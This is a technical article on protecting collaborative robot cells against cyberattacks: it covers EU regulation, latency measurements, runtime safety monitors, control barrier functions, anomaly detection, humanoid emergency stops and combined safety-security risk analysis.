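Engineers have long worried that encryption and authentication would slow safety messages down. Beuster and colleagues tested this in a paper for a September 2026 conference. In their setup, a sensor sent safety messages to a gateway over IO-Link Wireless, a radio standard for factory sensors. The gateway passed the messages to an industrial controller using OPC UA, a communication standard for industrial equipment, over wired Ethernet, Wi-Fi 6 or a private 5G network. The team measured 10,000 message cycles for each configuration.

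On the sensor's radio link, a message without cryptography took 1.50 milliseconds on average. Adding a message authentication code, a short tag that only someone with the secret key can compute, raised the average to 1.86 milliseconds. If the arm moves at 1.0 m/s towards a worker walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, the gap between them shrinks by less than a millimetre in the extra 0.36 milliseconds.

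The larger drawback was the space taken up in the radio schedule. With a 5-millisecond cycle, one track (the unit in which the gateway schedules its devices) could serve eight ordinary sensors. Safety framing, which adds counters and an error check to each message, halved that to four. The authentication code adds only four more bytes, but all the devices on a track share 37 bytes for messages from the gateway, so the number fell to two. A cell with eight wireless safety sensors would therefore need four tracks with authentication, compared with two with safety framing alone. A slower cycle might ease the limit, but it would lengthen the reaction time.

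On the second link, most of the added delay came from the safety protocol, not cryptography. The protocol sends a request and waits for a reply, which raised the average delay over 5G from 15 to 27 milliseconds. The strongest security setting added about 4 milliseconds more. On Ethernet and Wi-Fi, the security settings had too little effect to matter.

A safety link also has a watchdog, a timer that stops the machine if no valid message arrives in time. Engineers have to set the timeout longer than the longest normal delay, and the separation distance has to allow for that timeout. This table gives the delays at the strongest security setting and the combined distance the worker and the arm cover during the longest delay.

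| Second link | Average delay | Longest delay | Distance covered in the longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wired Ethernet | 4.1 ms | 9.8 ms | 2.5 cm |
| Wi-Fi 6 | 5.5 ms | 76.8 ms | 20 cm |
| Private 5G | 30.9 ms | 59.4 ms | 15 cm |

Beuster and colleagues prefer private 5G to Wi-Fi for safety functions because its longest delays were shorter in all five configurations they tried. This allows a shorter watchdog timeout with fewer false stops. 5G was better only in the rare long delays; it was slower on average, and its delays varied slightly more overall. An ordinary cable is better than either for a robot cell that stays in one place.

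The test ran for 10,000 cycles with a sensor reading every 50 milliseconds, so it lasted a little over eight minutes, which is short for a claim about worst cases. Even if none of 10,000 messages exceeds the watchdog time, the true share that do could be as high as 3 in 10,000. At 72,000 messages an hour, that would mean up to about 22 false stops an hour. The team tested a single sensor in an office, and plans tests with more devices and heavier traffic.

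The researchers themselves decided which settings matched each security level. They used the same authentication code on the sensor link for SRSL 1 and SRSL 2, and added encryption for SRSL 3. A manufacturer could reach the same levels by other means, with different costs.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Machinery Regulation deals with tampering that endangers people. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements whether or not an attack could injure anyone. It therefore covers sabotage that spoils the product but leaves every safety function intact. In Industrial Vehicle Technology International, Mbayin describes how altered calibration data in farming could go unnoticed until the harvest came in 20% below expectations. Similarly, a robot with a false calibration could weld 1 mm off target.

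The act applies in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe security incident affecting those products. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. These duties also cover products they sold before the act.

The remaining duties apply to new products from 11 December 2027. The manufacturer must assess cybersecurity risks during design, deliver the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. Cobots often work for longer than that, so an owner could have a working arm that no longer receives updates.

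The reporting duty should improve the thin record of attacks on robots. If Universal Robots learned in December that attackers were using the PolyScope 5 flaw, it would have to tell the authorities within a day. But the reports go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the public may not hear of them.

Automation World's *Beckhoff Products Meet Growing CRA and Machinery Regulations* reports the automation company Beckhoff's view that the international IEC 62443 series alone is not yet a sufficient basis for complying with the act. European committees are adapting the series. Beckhoff sells products for this market, but it has little to gain from understating the value of a standard to which it certifies its own systems.

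### The AI Act after the July 2026 omnibus

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, originally applied its full requirements for high-risk systems to AI safety components in machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July 2026. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the act's list of product laws, as AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

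Only a few provisions of the AI Act apply directly to high-risk AI in Section B products, including the rule that classifies a system as high-risk. The amended Article 2 does not include Articles 9 to 15, which contain the main technical requirements, among these provisions (official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

The omnibus removed Article 15, the most specific legal text on attacks against learned components, from direct application to machinery. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs crafted to make a model err. The Machinery Regulation does not name these attacks.

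*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) requires the European Commission to adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, that add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. Until it does, manufacturers should be free to rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act, according to a recital quoted in EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk organisation, adds that no harmonised standards on AI yet exist under the Machinery Regulation, though the regulation's general safety requirements apply to AI in full.

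A learned component counts as high-risk through this route only if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a safety component or itself a product under one of the listed laws. Second, the product must need third-party assessment. The omnibus narrows the first condition so that AI used only for purposes such as automation, performance optimisation or quality control, with no role in safety, is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

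In the bracket cell, a detector that replaces the scanner is clearly a safety component. The camera model that inspects finished parts normally is not, though a manufacturer of brake parts might have to consider the exception. A learned motion policy is harder to classify, because its purpose is automation but its failure could hurt someone. The second condition, that third-party assessment is required, will often settle the question, since an ordinary cobot cell doesn't need one. Whether a detector with frozen weights needs one again depends on what "self-evolving" means.

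The omnibus also delayed the high-risk duties for AI in listed products by 12 months, according to a separate guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The delay matters little for machinery because those duties no longer apply to it directly, so the date of the Commission's delegated act is more important.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

Great Britain still applies the Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008, which put the old EU Directive into British law and contain no equivalent of point 1.1.9. The Department for Business and Trade's *Notice of Publication 0139/26* (2026) designated standards under those regulations as recently as August. Northern Ireland follows EU machinery law under the Windsor Framework, which governs its trade with the EU, so the new requirements apply there. British firms that export machinery to the EU will also need to comply with the corruption rules.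 BSI, the British standards body, issued the draft of EN 50742 for comment as *BS EN 50742 Safety of machinery* (2025).

The United States has no federal equivalent of the Machinery Regulation, which sets tampering requirements that manufacturers must meet before they can sell a robot. US workplace safety law places the main duty on employers, who must keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, has no standard specifically for robots. The national industry standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, adopts ISO 10218:2025, including its cybersecurity clauses, but is voluntary.

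CISA's advisory on PolyScope 5 is also non-binding. A private US factory that left the flaw unpatched would not break any federal rule written for robots. If someone were then injured in an attack, the advisory could still help show that the employer should have recognised the hazard.

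## How can a cell stay safe when the robot's behaviour is compromised?

Passwords, signatures and firewalls make a robot cell harder to tamper with, but some attacks will get past them. To prepare, an integrator can assume that the task controller may command any movement, and place a much simpler device, called a safety monitor, between the controller and the motors. The monitor compares each proposed movement with a few measured limits, and slows or stops the arm before it exceeds a limit. Control engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance.

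The approach suits learned components because only the monitor has to be proven safe, not the motion policy. The monitor can be small enough to test thoroughly. The safety controller in the bracket cell already monitors speed and distance in this way.

### One control cycle

Suppose a learned policy moves the bracket arm and proposes a new speed every 10 milliseconds. Before the command reaches the motors, the monitor reads the distance to the nearest person from the laser scanner. It then works out how fast the arm may move at that distance. With the figures from the earlier distance example, and an arm that brakes at a steady 2.5 m/s², the required gap in metres at speed v is:

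S(v) = 0.46 + 0.74v + 0.2v²

The policy proposes 1.0 m/s, which needs a gap of 1.4 m.

| Measured gap | Highest permitted speed | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 m | 1.25 m/s | Passes the command unchanged |
| 1.2 m | 0.82 m/s | Slows the arm to 0.82 m/s on the same path |
| 0.4 m | None | Stops the arm and holds it still |

The cycle repeats every ten milliseconds. The monitor applies the same check whether the command comes from a sound policy, a hidden trigger or an intruder, so it can protect the worker from an attack that nobody has noticed.

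Protective checks cause some loss of production. Fraunhofer IKS, which built such checks around a learned policy for Hitachi, found that they sometimes intervened when the policy would have finished safely by itself. The institute considered the loss acceptable but published no figure for it.

### What independence requires

These protections don't help if an intruder in the task controller can also take over the monitor, so the monitor needs its own sensors. If it takes the arm's position from the task controller, one false calibration gives both the wrong position. Separate joint sensors and a scanner wired directly to the safety controller avoid this.

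The monitor also needs its own means of stopping the arm, because a monitor that can only send a stop request to the task controller depends on the device it is meant to overrule. In a conventional cell, the safety controller opens contactors, heavy switches that cut the motors' power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens design for an emergency stop of this type. Its dangerous failure rate is 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, low enough for PL e, and the two contactors account for only a fifth of that rate.

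Passwords, signing keys and updates need the same separation. If one maintenance account can update both controllers, an attacker needs only one stolen password to compromise both. A small firm may be tempted to merge the two update procedures because keeping them separate is a nuisance. A key switch that blocks remote changes to the monitor is a cheap alternative, as long as somebody turns it back after maintenance.

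Finally, the monitor should be simple enough to check completely. *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a way to do this for a supervisor that switches a robot between safety modes. Software generates both the supervisor's code and a reference model, then derives a set of tests from the model. If the code passes them all, it is correct, provided certain assumptions about the implementation hold. The researchers also planted faults in the code to see whether the tests would catch them. This method could not be used to test a policy with billions of weights.

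Some new products make the monitor more complex. In June, NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics, which combines AI computing and safety functions in one system. One part uses AI agents and cameras mounted outside the robot to control what the robot does. The advantage of these cameras is that they give the system a view that doesn't depend on the robot's own sensors. But the agents are learned components, so a misleading object in the scene might affect them too.

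NVIDIA says Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is building the system into its software for detecting people. NVIDIA's inspection laboratory helps customers prepare for certification, but outside bodies grant it. A buyer should ask for evidence that an intruder in the AI software can't reach the safety functions running beside it.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function gives the monitor a rule with a mathematical proof behind it. The engineer chooses a quantity h that is positive when the situation is safe and zero at the limit. To keep an arm at least 0.3 m from a person, h can be the measured distance d minus that margin:

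h = d − 0.3

The monitor then allows only movements that satisfy a condition on how fast h changes:

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

The constant α sets how quickly the arm may use up its remaining margin. The condition allows a fast approach when h is large, but when h reaches zero the right-hand side is also zero, so h can't fall any further. A cell that starts safe therefore stays safe as long as the condition holds.

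If the person stands still and the arm moves straight towards them at speed v, h shrinks at the rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ α × (d − 0.3). With α at 2 per second, the arm may approach at 1.0 m/s from 0.8 m away and at 0.4 m/s from 0.5 m, and it must stop at 0.3 m. The monitor passes commands within the limit unchanged and reduces faster ones to the limit. For an arm with six joints and several limits, it searches for the movement that satisfies every condition and is closest to the one proposed.

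If a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, their speed is subtracted from the arm's speed limit, which becomes v ≤ 2 × (d − 0.3) − 1.6. The arm must now stop when the person is 1.1 m away. At 0.8 m the limit is −0.6 m/s, so the arm must back away, which an arm bolted to a bench can do only for a short distance.

No controller can keep a robot arm away from a person who keeps walking towards it, so speed and separation monitoring aims only to stop the arm before the person reaches it. This can be expressed as h = d − S(v), where d is the distance between the person and the arm, and S(v) is the required gap from the control cycle. If the arm is moving at 1.0 m/s as the person walks towards it, it has to decelerate at about 2.3 m/s², which is within its braking limit of 2.5 m/s². Once the arm has stopped, the person may come as close as they like.

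The proof assumes that d is the true distance. If an attacker adds 0.5 m to every reading in the first example, the monitor still computes a gap of 0.5 m when the arm touches the person, and allows a speed of 0.4 m/s. That speed is below the 0.54 m/s limit for the chest but three times the 0.13 m/s limit for the face. If the attacker instead freezes the reading at 0.8 m, the arm keeps moving at 1.0 m/s until it hits the person.

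In both cases, the monitor's calculated value of h stays positive throughout, and the log shows every condition as met. Engineers can subtract a margin from d, perhaps 5 cm, to allow for ordinary measurement error, but an attacker can introduce a larger error. A second sensor of a different type is more useful, because the attacker then has to falsify both sensors' readings consistently.

### CSI:Cobot and the design of safety controllers

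Somebody still has to decide which hazards the monitor responds to, how it responds and when work may resume. The universities of York and Sheffield studied this in the CSI:Cobot project, whose final report appeared in 2022. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Confident Safety Integration for Cobots (CSI:Cobot)* describes two case studies and research in safety engineering, machine learning and security. One case was the spot-welding cell discussed earlier under tool hazards, which the team copied from a British company's cell. The other was a mobile cobot that carried parts between machine tools at a research centre in Sheffield.

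*Verified synthesis of optimal safety controllers for human-robot collaboration* (Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) starts from a list of hazards in the welding cell and sets out possible responses to each, such as slowing the robot or switching off the welder, and ways to resume work. Software combines these options with a probabilistic model of the operator, the robot and the welder. A model checker, a program that works through every state of the model, then compares the possible controllers for risk, productivity and nuisance to the operator. The researchers translate one of the best into working code.

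In the model, hazardous situations ended without an accident 97% of the time on average with the safety controller and 87% without it. The lowest figure was 63% in both cases, so the controller seems not to have made the worst situation any safer.

The goal the researchers gave the software also made a large difference. In the original version of the model, with all seven risk factors included, a search that rewarded productivity led to 72% freedom from accidents on average, compared with 100% when the search rewarded only the safety controller's own actions. A factory that lets software choose its safety controller needs to examine the software's goal as carefully as the result.

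The team tested the code in a digital twin, a simulation of the cell that exchanges the same kinds of messages as the real equipment. A simulated operator reached across the workbench and walked up to the welder, with waiting times that varied between runs. In another scenario, a second operator walked to the welder while the first reached across the workbench. Covid-19 restrictions kept the researchers out of the laboratory, so they did not test the controller in the physical cell.

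Stefanakos, Calinescu and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot*, scored the delay and risk of three ways the mobile cobot could respond to a hazard. In one part of the process, stopping scored 20 for delay and 0 for risk, slowing down scored 13 and 2, and taking another route scored 15 and 1. A laptop checked 456,976 combinations of settings in just under an hour and identified those with the best trade-offs.

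The team assumed the hazard probabilities and risk values instead of measuring them, so the settings are the best ones only under those assumptions. Stefanakos and colleagues tested one controller, again in a digital twin. The log records the operator's arrival beside the robot at 19:46:00 and the safety controller's stop request at 19:46:14. The trial shows that the controller issued the right commands in the right order. But because the robot was idle during those 14 seconds, the trial is poor evidence of how fast the controller would react to someone stepping in front of a moving robot.

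The project's security work included threat modelling, security policies, intrusion detection and continuous user authentication, which keeps checking that the person working with the robot is the authorised user. The researchers also studied attackers who imitate an authorised user's behaviour. This work was mostly separate from the controller synthesis. The hazards in both synthesis studies arise from the positions and actions of people and machines, and the resulting controllers are as vulnerable to false sensor readings from an attacker as a barrier function is.

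In its last phase, the project worked with the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, to bring the methods closer to industrial use. The funding programme has since become the Centre for Assuring Autonomy and reviewed 26 demonstrator projects, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review*. The University of Toronto hosts a description of the mobile robot as a case study. Stefanakos and colleagues planned to try their controller on the real robot, and the Centre lists physical demonstrations among the project's outcomes, but neither study reports running a synthesised controller on a physical cobot.

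### Detecting abnormal behaviour

A monitor with fixed limits responds only when the robot exceeds them. A behaviour-based detector instead compares the robot's behaviour with its normal behaviour and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. It can use three kinds of data, each suited to detecting different attacks.

Motion data can reveal a false position. For example, the camera-based method from 2025 that caught replayed measurements detected deviations of 2 to 5 mm at the tool.

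Motor current reveals changes in load because it rises with torque. A 5 kg bracket held 0.8 m from the shoulder joint adds about 39 newton-metres of torque, which disappears if the gripper drops the bracket. Moving the bracket 1 mm off its path changes the torque by only about 0.05 newton-metres, which friction would easily mask.

Network data can reveal an intruder before the arm moves. A command to reprogram the robot mid-shift is suspicious whatever the arm is doing. Traffic analysis based on machine learning is less precise. At the 97% accuracy of the University of Waterloo study, a factory that checked 1,000 actions a day would misclassify about 30 of them.

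False alarms are the main obstacle to letting such a detector stop the robot. Suppose it compares the arm's measured and expected positions 100 times a second, and the normal difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 mm. If the errors follow a normal distribution and are independent of each other, the choice of threshold has these consequences:

| Alarm threshold | False alarms | False alarms in 4,000 hours |
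|---|---|---|
| 0.6 mm | About 970 an hour | 3.9 million |
| 0.8 mm | About 23 an hour | 91,000 |
| 1.0 mm | One every 5 hours | 825 |
| 1.2 mm | One every 1,400 hours | 3 |

With the 1.0 mm threshold, if each false stop takes five minutes to clear, the cell loses about 69 hours a year, plus any parts the interruptions ruin. With the 1.2 mm threshold, it loses almost no time, but an attacker can shift a weld by a millimetre without causing an alarm. Real errors tend to come in runs and include more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so a real detector would probably need an even wider threshold.

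Even three false alarms a year would far outnumber attacks. At one compromise in 100 years, the illustrative rate from the discussion of failure rates, the factory would have about 280 false alarms for every genuine one. Technicians would soon learn to press reset without checking. A better response to a single alarm is to slow the arm to the speed limit for contact, save the images and logs, and ask someone to investigate. The cell can reserve the full stop for when a safety limit is broken or two unrelated detectors both raise an alarm.

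Good figures on false alarms from working cobot cells are scarce. Ding and colleagues left the rate of false stops in their humanoid cell to a later study. Laboratory results would also be hard to transfer, because the false-alarm rate depends on how much normal behaviour varies. A learned policy is the component that most needs monitoring, but its path changes with every new image, so a detector needs looser thresholds for it than for a written program, which repeats almost the same path every time.

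### When stopping is not safe

A protective stop is safe only if the stationary robot is harmless. An arm stopped in free space usually is, but if the arm has trapped someone's hand against the fixture, applying the brakes keeps the hand trapped.

In the contact model from ISO/TS 15066, the hand has a stiffness of 75 N/mm, so at the 140 N limit for sustained pressure, the arm has compressed the tissue by about 1.9 mm. Backing away by 2 mm would release the trapped hand, but moving 2 mm the wrong way would roughly double the force. The safest automatic retreat is to retrace the last few millimetres slowly, using the safety controller's own record of the arm's position rather than a path from the task controller.

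When a robot stops with a load suspended, its brakes hold up the arm, but the gripper must still hold the load. A vacuum gripper drops its load if the vacuum fails, so a stop with a casting above the bench can become more dangerous the longer it lasts.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that automation teams should approve an exit state for a robot in advance, because stopping halfway through an action can create risks of its own. The article also separates a withdrawn authorisation from a fault or a hazard. A supervisor who suspects that someone has poisoned a policy may want to withdraw its permission to act, even though its present movement is perfectly safe. Applied to the bracket cell and to a walking robot, exit states could look like this:

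| Moment of withdrawal | Result of a plain stop | Possible exit state |
|---|---|---|
| Empty arm in free space | A stationary arm | Stay stopped |
| Arm carrying a heavy part | A load that depends on the gripper | Lower the part onto the nearest clear support, then stop |
| Arm pressing on a trapped hand | A hand that stays trapped | Retrace a few millimetres, then stop |
| Humanoid in the middle of a step | A fall, if the stop cuts the power | Finish the step and stand balanced |

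Existing schemes may already define some exits. Gill-Lakhowal mentions PackML, a standard set of operating states for packaging machines, and ISA-88, a standard for batch processes, but advises teams to check which situations they cover. Gill-Lakhowal also recommends withdrawing authorisation at random moments and comparing what the robot does with the approved plan. If 2% of the cycle has no safe exit, about 150 random withdrawals would have a 95% chance of hitting that part at least once. The team should also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors, because at 1.0 m/s a delay of 200 milliseconds adds 20 cm of unauthorised movement.

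A compromised task controller can't be relied on to carry out the exit, such as by lowering a load gently, so the safety controller would have to do it. It would need its own stored movements and a record of where the clear supports are, which would make it larger and harder to verify. For many cells it will be simpler to change the hardware, with a gripper that holds its load without power, a fixture with no pinch points, or a path that never passes over a person.

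### A humanoid that has to keep balancing

Emergency stops need rethinking for two-legged robots, because cutting the power of a walking humanoid makes it fall over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the fail-passive gap. Conventional safety standards assume that a machine without power is safe, whereas a humanoid is safe only while software keeps it balanced. The problem now extends beyond laboratories. NVIDIA names Amazon, Schaeffler and Toyota's Canadian factories among the customers for Agility's humanoids.

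Ding and colleagues built a 3 m by 1.5 m cell around a Unitree G1, a small humanoid that carried a one-inch cube between two stations. A light curtain guarded the open side. If someone crossed it, a safety-rated controller sent a stop command by radio, and the robot had to come to a balanced standstill. A watchdog timer on the robot triggered the same stop if the radio link failed.

The team cut the link in four ways, three times each. The robot reached a stable standstill every time, in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds, and never fell. Twelve successes are encouraging, but at 95% confidence the failure rate could still be as high as about 22%. The paper does not yet report how far the robot travels before it stops.

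Its worst-case response time of about 1.1 seconds also looks slightly low. The listed delays add up to that figure only if the radio delay stays within its ordinary limit of 39 milliseconds. If the radio delay reaches the 192 milliseconds that the watchdog allows, the total is about 1.27 seconds, close to the slowest trial. In that time a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2 m, which is more than the shorter side of the cell, and the robot may be walking towards them.

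A faster stop isn't always safer, because a legged robot that brakes too hard can lose its balance. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to put that foot down in the right place before it can stand still. The separation distance therefore has to allow for the point in the step when stopping takes longest.

The light curtain and the safety-rated controller can meet established standards. Ding and colleagues do not claim this for the robot's own response, because nobody has established how often its balancing software fails. In their setup, industrial control software receives the stop command on the robot's ordinary onboard computer, which also runs the balancing software. This gives engineers a standard interface, but the computer is not safety-rated. Sharing the computer also weakens the separation between monitor and robot, since an intruder who controls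 it might both block the stop command and alter the balancing.

As partial measures, the paper suggests limiting the walking speed and physically protecting people from a falling robot. It also describes a learned monitor, which some of the same researchers helped to develop, that predicts whether the robot can still reach a balanced stop and triggers the stop before it becomes impossible. This could reduce the number of falls, but because the monitor is itself learned, it provides no failure rate that a certifier could use. Until someone builds a balancing controller that is separate from the rest of the robot's software and has its own safety evidence, keeping people out of falling range is the more convincing protection.

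### What a monitor leaves unguarded

A monitor can only protect against hazards that affect what it measures. A distance monitor won't detect an under-tightened screw, and a speed monitor won't stop the arm from moving a knife slowly towards someone's forearm. Engineers can add limits on the arm's workspace, wrist angle or gripper state. Each limit blocks some attacks but makes the monitor harder to check. In the original CSI:Cobot model, the model checker had to examine 322 states for one hazard and 21,670 for seven risk factors.

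An attacker who wants to hurt someone also has good reason to target the monitor, as the Triton intruders targeted safety controllers. The monitor's stored limits, sensors and update path therefore deserve the strongest protection in the cell.

The attacker may not even need to break into the robot. If a stop is dangerous at certain moments, an attacker can cause harm by triggering one then. For example, interrupting the humanoid's radio link makes it stop as designed, and the attacker can do this while the robot is in the middle of a step.

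## How could functional safety standards be extended to compromised behaviour?

CENELEC's December 2025 draft of EN 50742, the planned European standard on protecting machinery against corruption, makes a disputable claim in its introduction: "Vulnerabilities cannot create new hazards." If this is right, a manufacturer can start from the hazards already in its risk assessment and ask which of them an attacker could trigger. If it is wrong, a threat analysis that starts from those hazards will miss attacks that create new ones.

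### Can an attack create a new hazard?

In machinery safety, a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a moving mass, a sharp edge or a hot surface. An intruder who rewrites a program adds none of these to the bracket cell, since the arm still weighs 20 kg and its motors have the same power. Under ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing machinery risks, the manufacturer should already have identified every hazard. According to the draft, an attacker can run the machine outside safe parameters or degrade its safety functions. Either would let a known hazard injure someone.

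Gleirscher and colleagues use terms that fit this view, dividing the cause of an accident into the hazard, which is the machine's part, and an environmental condition, which covers everything else. For example, an arm moving towards a shared area is the hazard, and an operator walking to the same area is the condition. The cause stays latent as long as something can still prevent the accident. An attack can disable the prevention, but the arm and the operator were both there before it. Gleirscher and colleagues also cite a 1986 thesis that sorted the hazards of working with robots into impact and trapping, and most injuries that a hijacked cobot could cause still fit one of the two.

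The draft's position also saves work. IBF Solutions describes the standard as focused on keeping known safety functions effective rather than on new hazards, so a small manufacturer could add a threat column to its existing risk assessment instead of starting a second one.

For a risk assessment to be useful, the integrator has to describe who could get hurt, by what and during which task, rather than just name a hazard such as "moving mass", because the choice of protection depends on those details. The integrator can list the arm's movements if it follows a written program, but not if it runs a general-purpose learned policy. If the arm can pick up any of 20 objects on the bench and put each one in any of 10 places, it has 200 possible moves and about 40,000 sequences of two. It could balance a casting on the edge of the bench above someone's feet, or offer the worker a knife blade-first.

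Cuts and falling objects are standard entries in any hazard list, but an integrator who never expected the arm to hold a knife won't have chosen any protection against it.

The sentence is therefore right about kinds of harm but wrong about the situations that engineers design protection for. It holds well for a machine with one tool and one job, provided the assessment covers everything the arm can physically do, not only what it is programmed to do. The bracket arm shows why that condition matters, because its assessment listed a collision but set the speed limit for the chest, and the altered path ran at face height. The sentence holds least well for a general-purpose policy, where nobody has listed even the ordinary behaviour.

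The sentence is in the introduction, so it imposes no requirement. CENELEC could replace it with advice to repeat the search for hazardous situations while assuming that an attacker controls the task.

### Analysing safety and security together

Safety engineers and security engineers calculate risk differently. As Gleirscher and colleagues explain, a safety engineer multiplies the likelihood of a hazard by its severity. A security engineer considers the threat and the attacker's access alongside the possible losses, which include trade secrets and reputation as well as injuries. The theft of a production recipe could therefore be the top risk in a security assessment and be absent from a safety assessment. *From bits to atoms* warns that separate assessments can also overlook risks that arise between software, sensors and actuators.

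Several methods combine the two analyses. The questions in this table apply them to Gleirscher and colleagues' spot-welding cell.

| Method | How it works | A question for the welding cell |
|---|---|---|
| STPA-Sec | Engineers model the cell as controllers that send commands and receive feedback, then look for commands that would be unsafe | Who could suppress the "welder off" command while an operator is close? |
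| Security-informed HAZOP | A team applies guide words such as "too much", "too little" and "too late" to each function | What if the operator's position arrives too late, and who could delay it? |
| Combined fault and attack tree | Engineers start from an accident and trace its causes backwards, joining them with AND and OR | Which single fault or intrusion would leave the welder on? |

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) and HAZOP (Hazard and Operability Study) began as safety methods, and their security versions also consider deliberate causes. STPA suits behavioural compromise best because it can find cases in which every function works and the system meets every requirement, yet the machine still reaches an unsafe state. HAZOP is probably easier for a small team because its guide words provide a checklist. Gleirscher and colleagues caution that such structured methods are only as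 good as the experts who apply them.

A tree is easier for outsiders to review. In the welding cell, an operator suffers a burn if the welder is on AND the operator is close AND the cut-off fails. The cut-off fails if a relay sticks OR an intruder alters its settings. Engineers can assign a failure rate to the relay but not to the intruder, so they can't calculate one overall probability from the tree. The tree can still show that a single intrusion would trigger several branches at once.

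Under the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF), which Nikita Johnson and a co-author developed, the safety and security teams work separately with their own methods but agree in advance on synchronisation points, where they exchange specified information and settle trade-offs. This avoids the extremes of teams barely talking and everybody having to master a single merged method. It looks like the most realistic arrangement for robot cells, since few engineers are expert in both fields.

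IEC TR 63069, the earlier guidance on combining the two sets of standards, recommends a simpler approach in which security engineers establish a protected perimeter and safety engineers do their analysis inside it. This approach is reasonable for an intruder on the office network. But a misleading object on the bench gets past the perimeter through the camera, and a poisoned model does so as a supplier's signed update.

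### A worked example in the spot-welding cell

Gleirscher and colleagues list the welding cell's safety requirements in one table and classes of robot attack in another, but do not connect the two. The attack, distances and new requirements in this example are therefore illustrative, not findings from their paper.

One accident in their analysis is a burn from welding sparks. To prevent it, the cell has to switch off the welder and stop the robot when someone comes close to the welding spot.

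Suppose sparks can burn someone up to 0.5 m away. The cell switches the welder off when a person comes within 1.0 m, and the switch-off takes 0.3 seconds. An operator walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.48 m in that time, so the sparks stop when the operator is still 0.52 m away.

An engineer using STPA-Sec would ask how someone might suppress or delay the "welder off" command. An intruder could do it by changing the stored distance from 1.0 m to 0.3 m. No component fails, because the scanner still measures correctly and the controller still applies its rule. An inspector who tests the cell against its stored settings will find nothing wrong. But an operator who walks up to the welder is within range of the sparks for about 0.43 seconds before it switches off. If the operator stops 0.4 m away to look at the weld, the welder never switches off.

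The analysis adds four requirements to the original one:

- The safety controller accepts a new distance only while a key switch at the cell is in the "change" position.
- At every start and at fixed intervals, the safety controller compares the stored distance with a signed copy. If they differ, it switches off the welder and stops the robot.
- A light curtain with a direct connection to the welder's power supply enforces a minimum distance that no stored value can change.
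- Inspectors measure the distance at which the welder actually switches off and compare it with the original design, not with the stored setting.

The light curtain is the strongest of these, because it still works if an intruder gets past the other three. It is also the only one that needs much new hardware.

The security team might want the controller to authenticate every scanner message as well, which takes time. The margin in this example is 2 cm, which a walking operator covers in 12.5 milliseconds. If authentication takes longer than that, the safety team has to enlarge the 1.0 m zone. The teams would settle this at a synchronisation point, but they may have to revisit it later because, as Gleirscher and colleagues note, a design that is safe and secure on paper can lose either property when engineers choose how to build it.

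### Assuming compromise in the risk assessment

Machinery manufacturers already have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a worker reaching over a guard. A revised standard could treat a compromised task controller the same way, requiring the integrator to assess how the cell could harm people if an attacker chose its commands. This is an inference from gaps in the existing documents, not a published proposal.

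Several documents come close to extending functional safety to compromised behaviour. IEC 62061 excludes specific security measures from its scope and refers readers to IEC TR 63074 (IEC, 2021). The later version of that report, IEC TS 63074, focuses on malicious actions, but a catalogue entry from the Slovenian standards body shows that it excludes rewiring and physical bypassing (SIST, 2024). ISO/TR 22100-4 connects ISO 12100 with IT security, but offers guidance without detailed specifications and also excludes physical bypassing (SIST, 2021).

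Because of these exclusions, an attack that causes false stops until a supervisor bypasses the scanner starts inside the scope of both documents and ends outside it. The obvious place to fix this is ISO 12100, which ISO is revising. ISO/DIS 12100:2025 is a draft of the new edition.

The time required is a serious objection. A cell with eight safety functions and five things an attacker might alter (the task, the sensing, the settings, the display and the number of false stops) raises 40 questions. If two engineers spend half an hour on each, that takes 40 person-hours before they fix anything. Pilz's *prEN 50742* outlines an online course for groups of up to 30, whose target groups include integrators and plant operators. But the course lasts half a day, which is enough to learn the terms and not much more.

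Gleirscher and colleagues report that many manufacturers found the 2011 and 2016 robot safety documents lacking in guidance and examples, so they went back to fences and other barriers. A longer assessment could lead more small firms to do the same. That would be the right outcome for some cells, but for others, robot makers could supply a completed analysis of the bare arm, leaving the integrator to cover only the tool, the workpiece and the layout.

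### A behaviour envelope that holds for any command

If nobody can list everything a learned policy might do, a standard could instead require the integrator to specify limits on the arm's workspace, speed, force and tool. These limits would form a behaviour envelope, which a separate safety monitor would enforce whatever the task controller commanded.

*From bits to atoms* makes the closest published proposal. It calls for checking each planned action against physical constraints, and for runtime assurance and hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands. Part of this idea appeared in the 1986 thesis, which recommended a separate safety monitor, with measures designed for each mode of operation and tested against both intended and abnormal behaviour.

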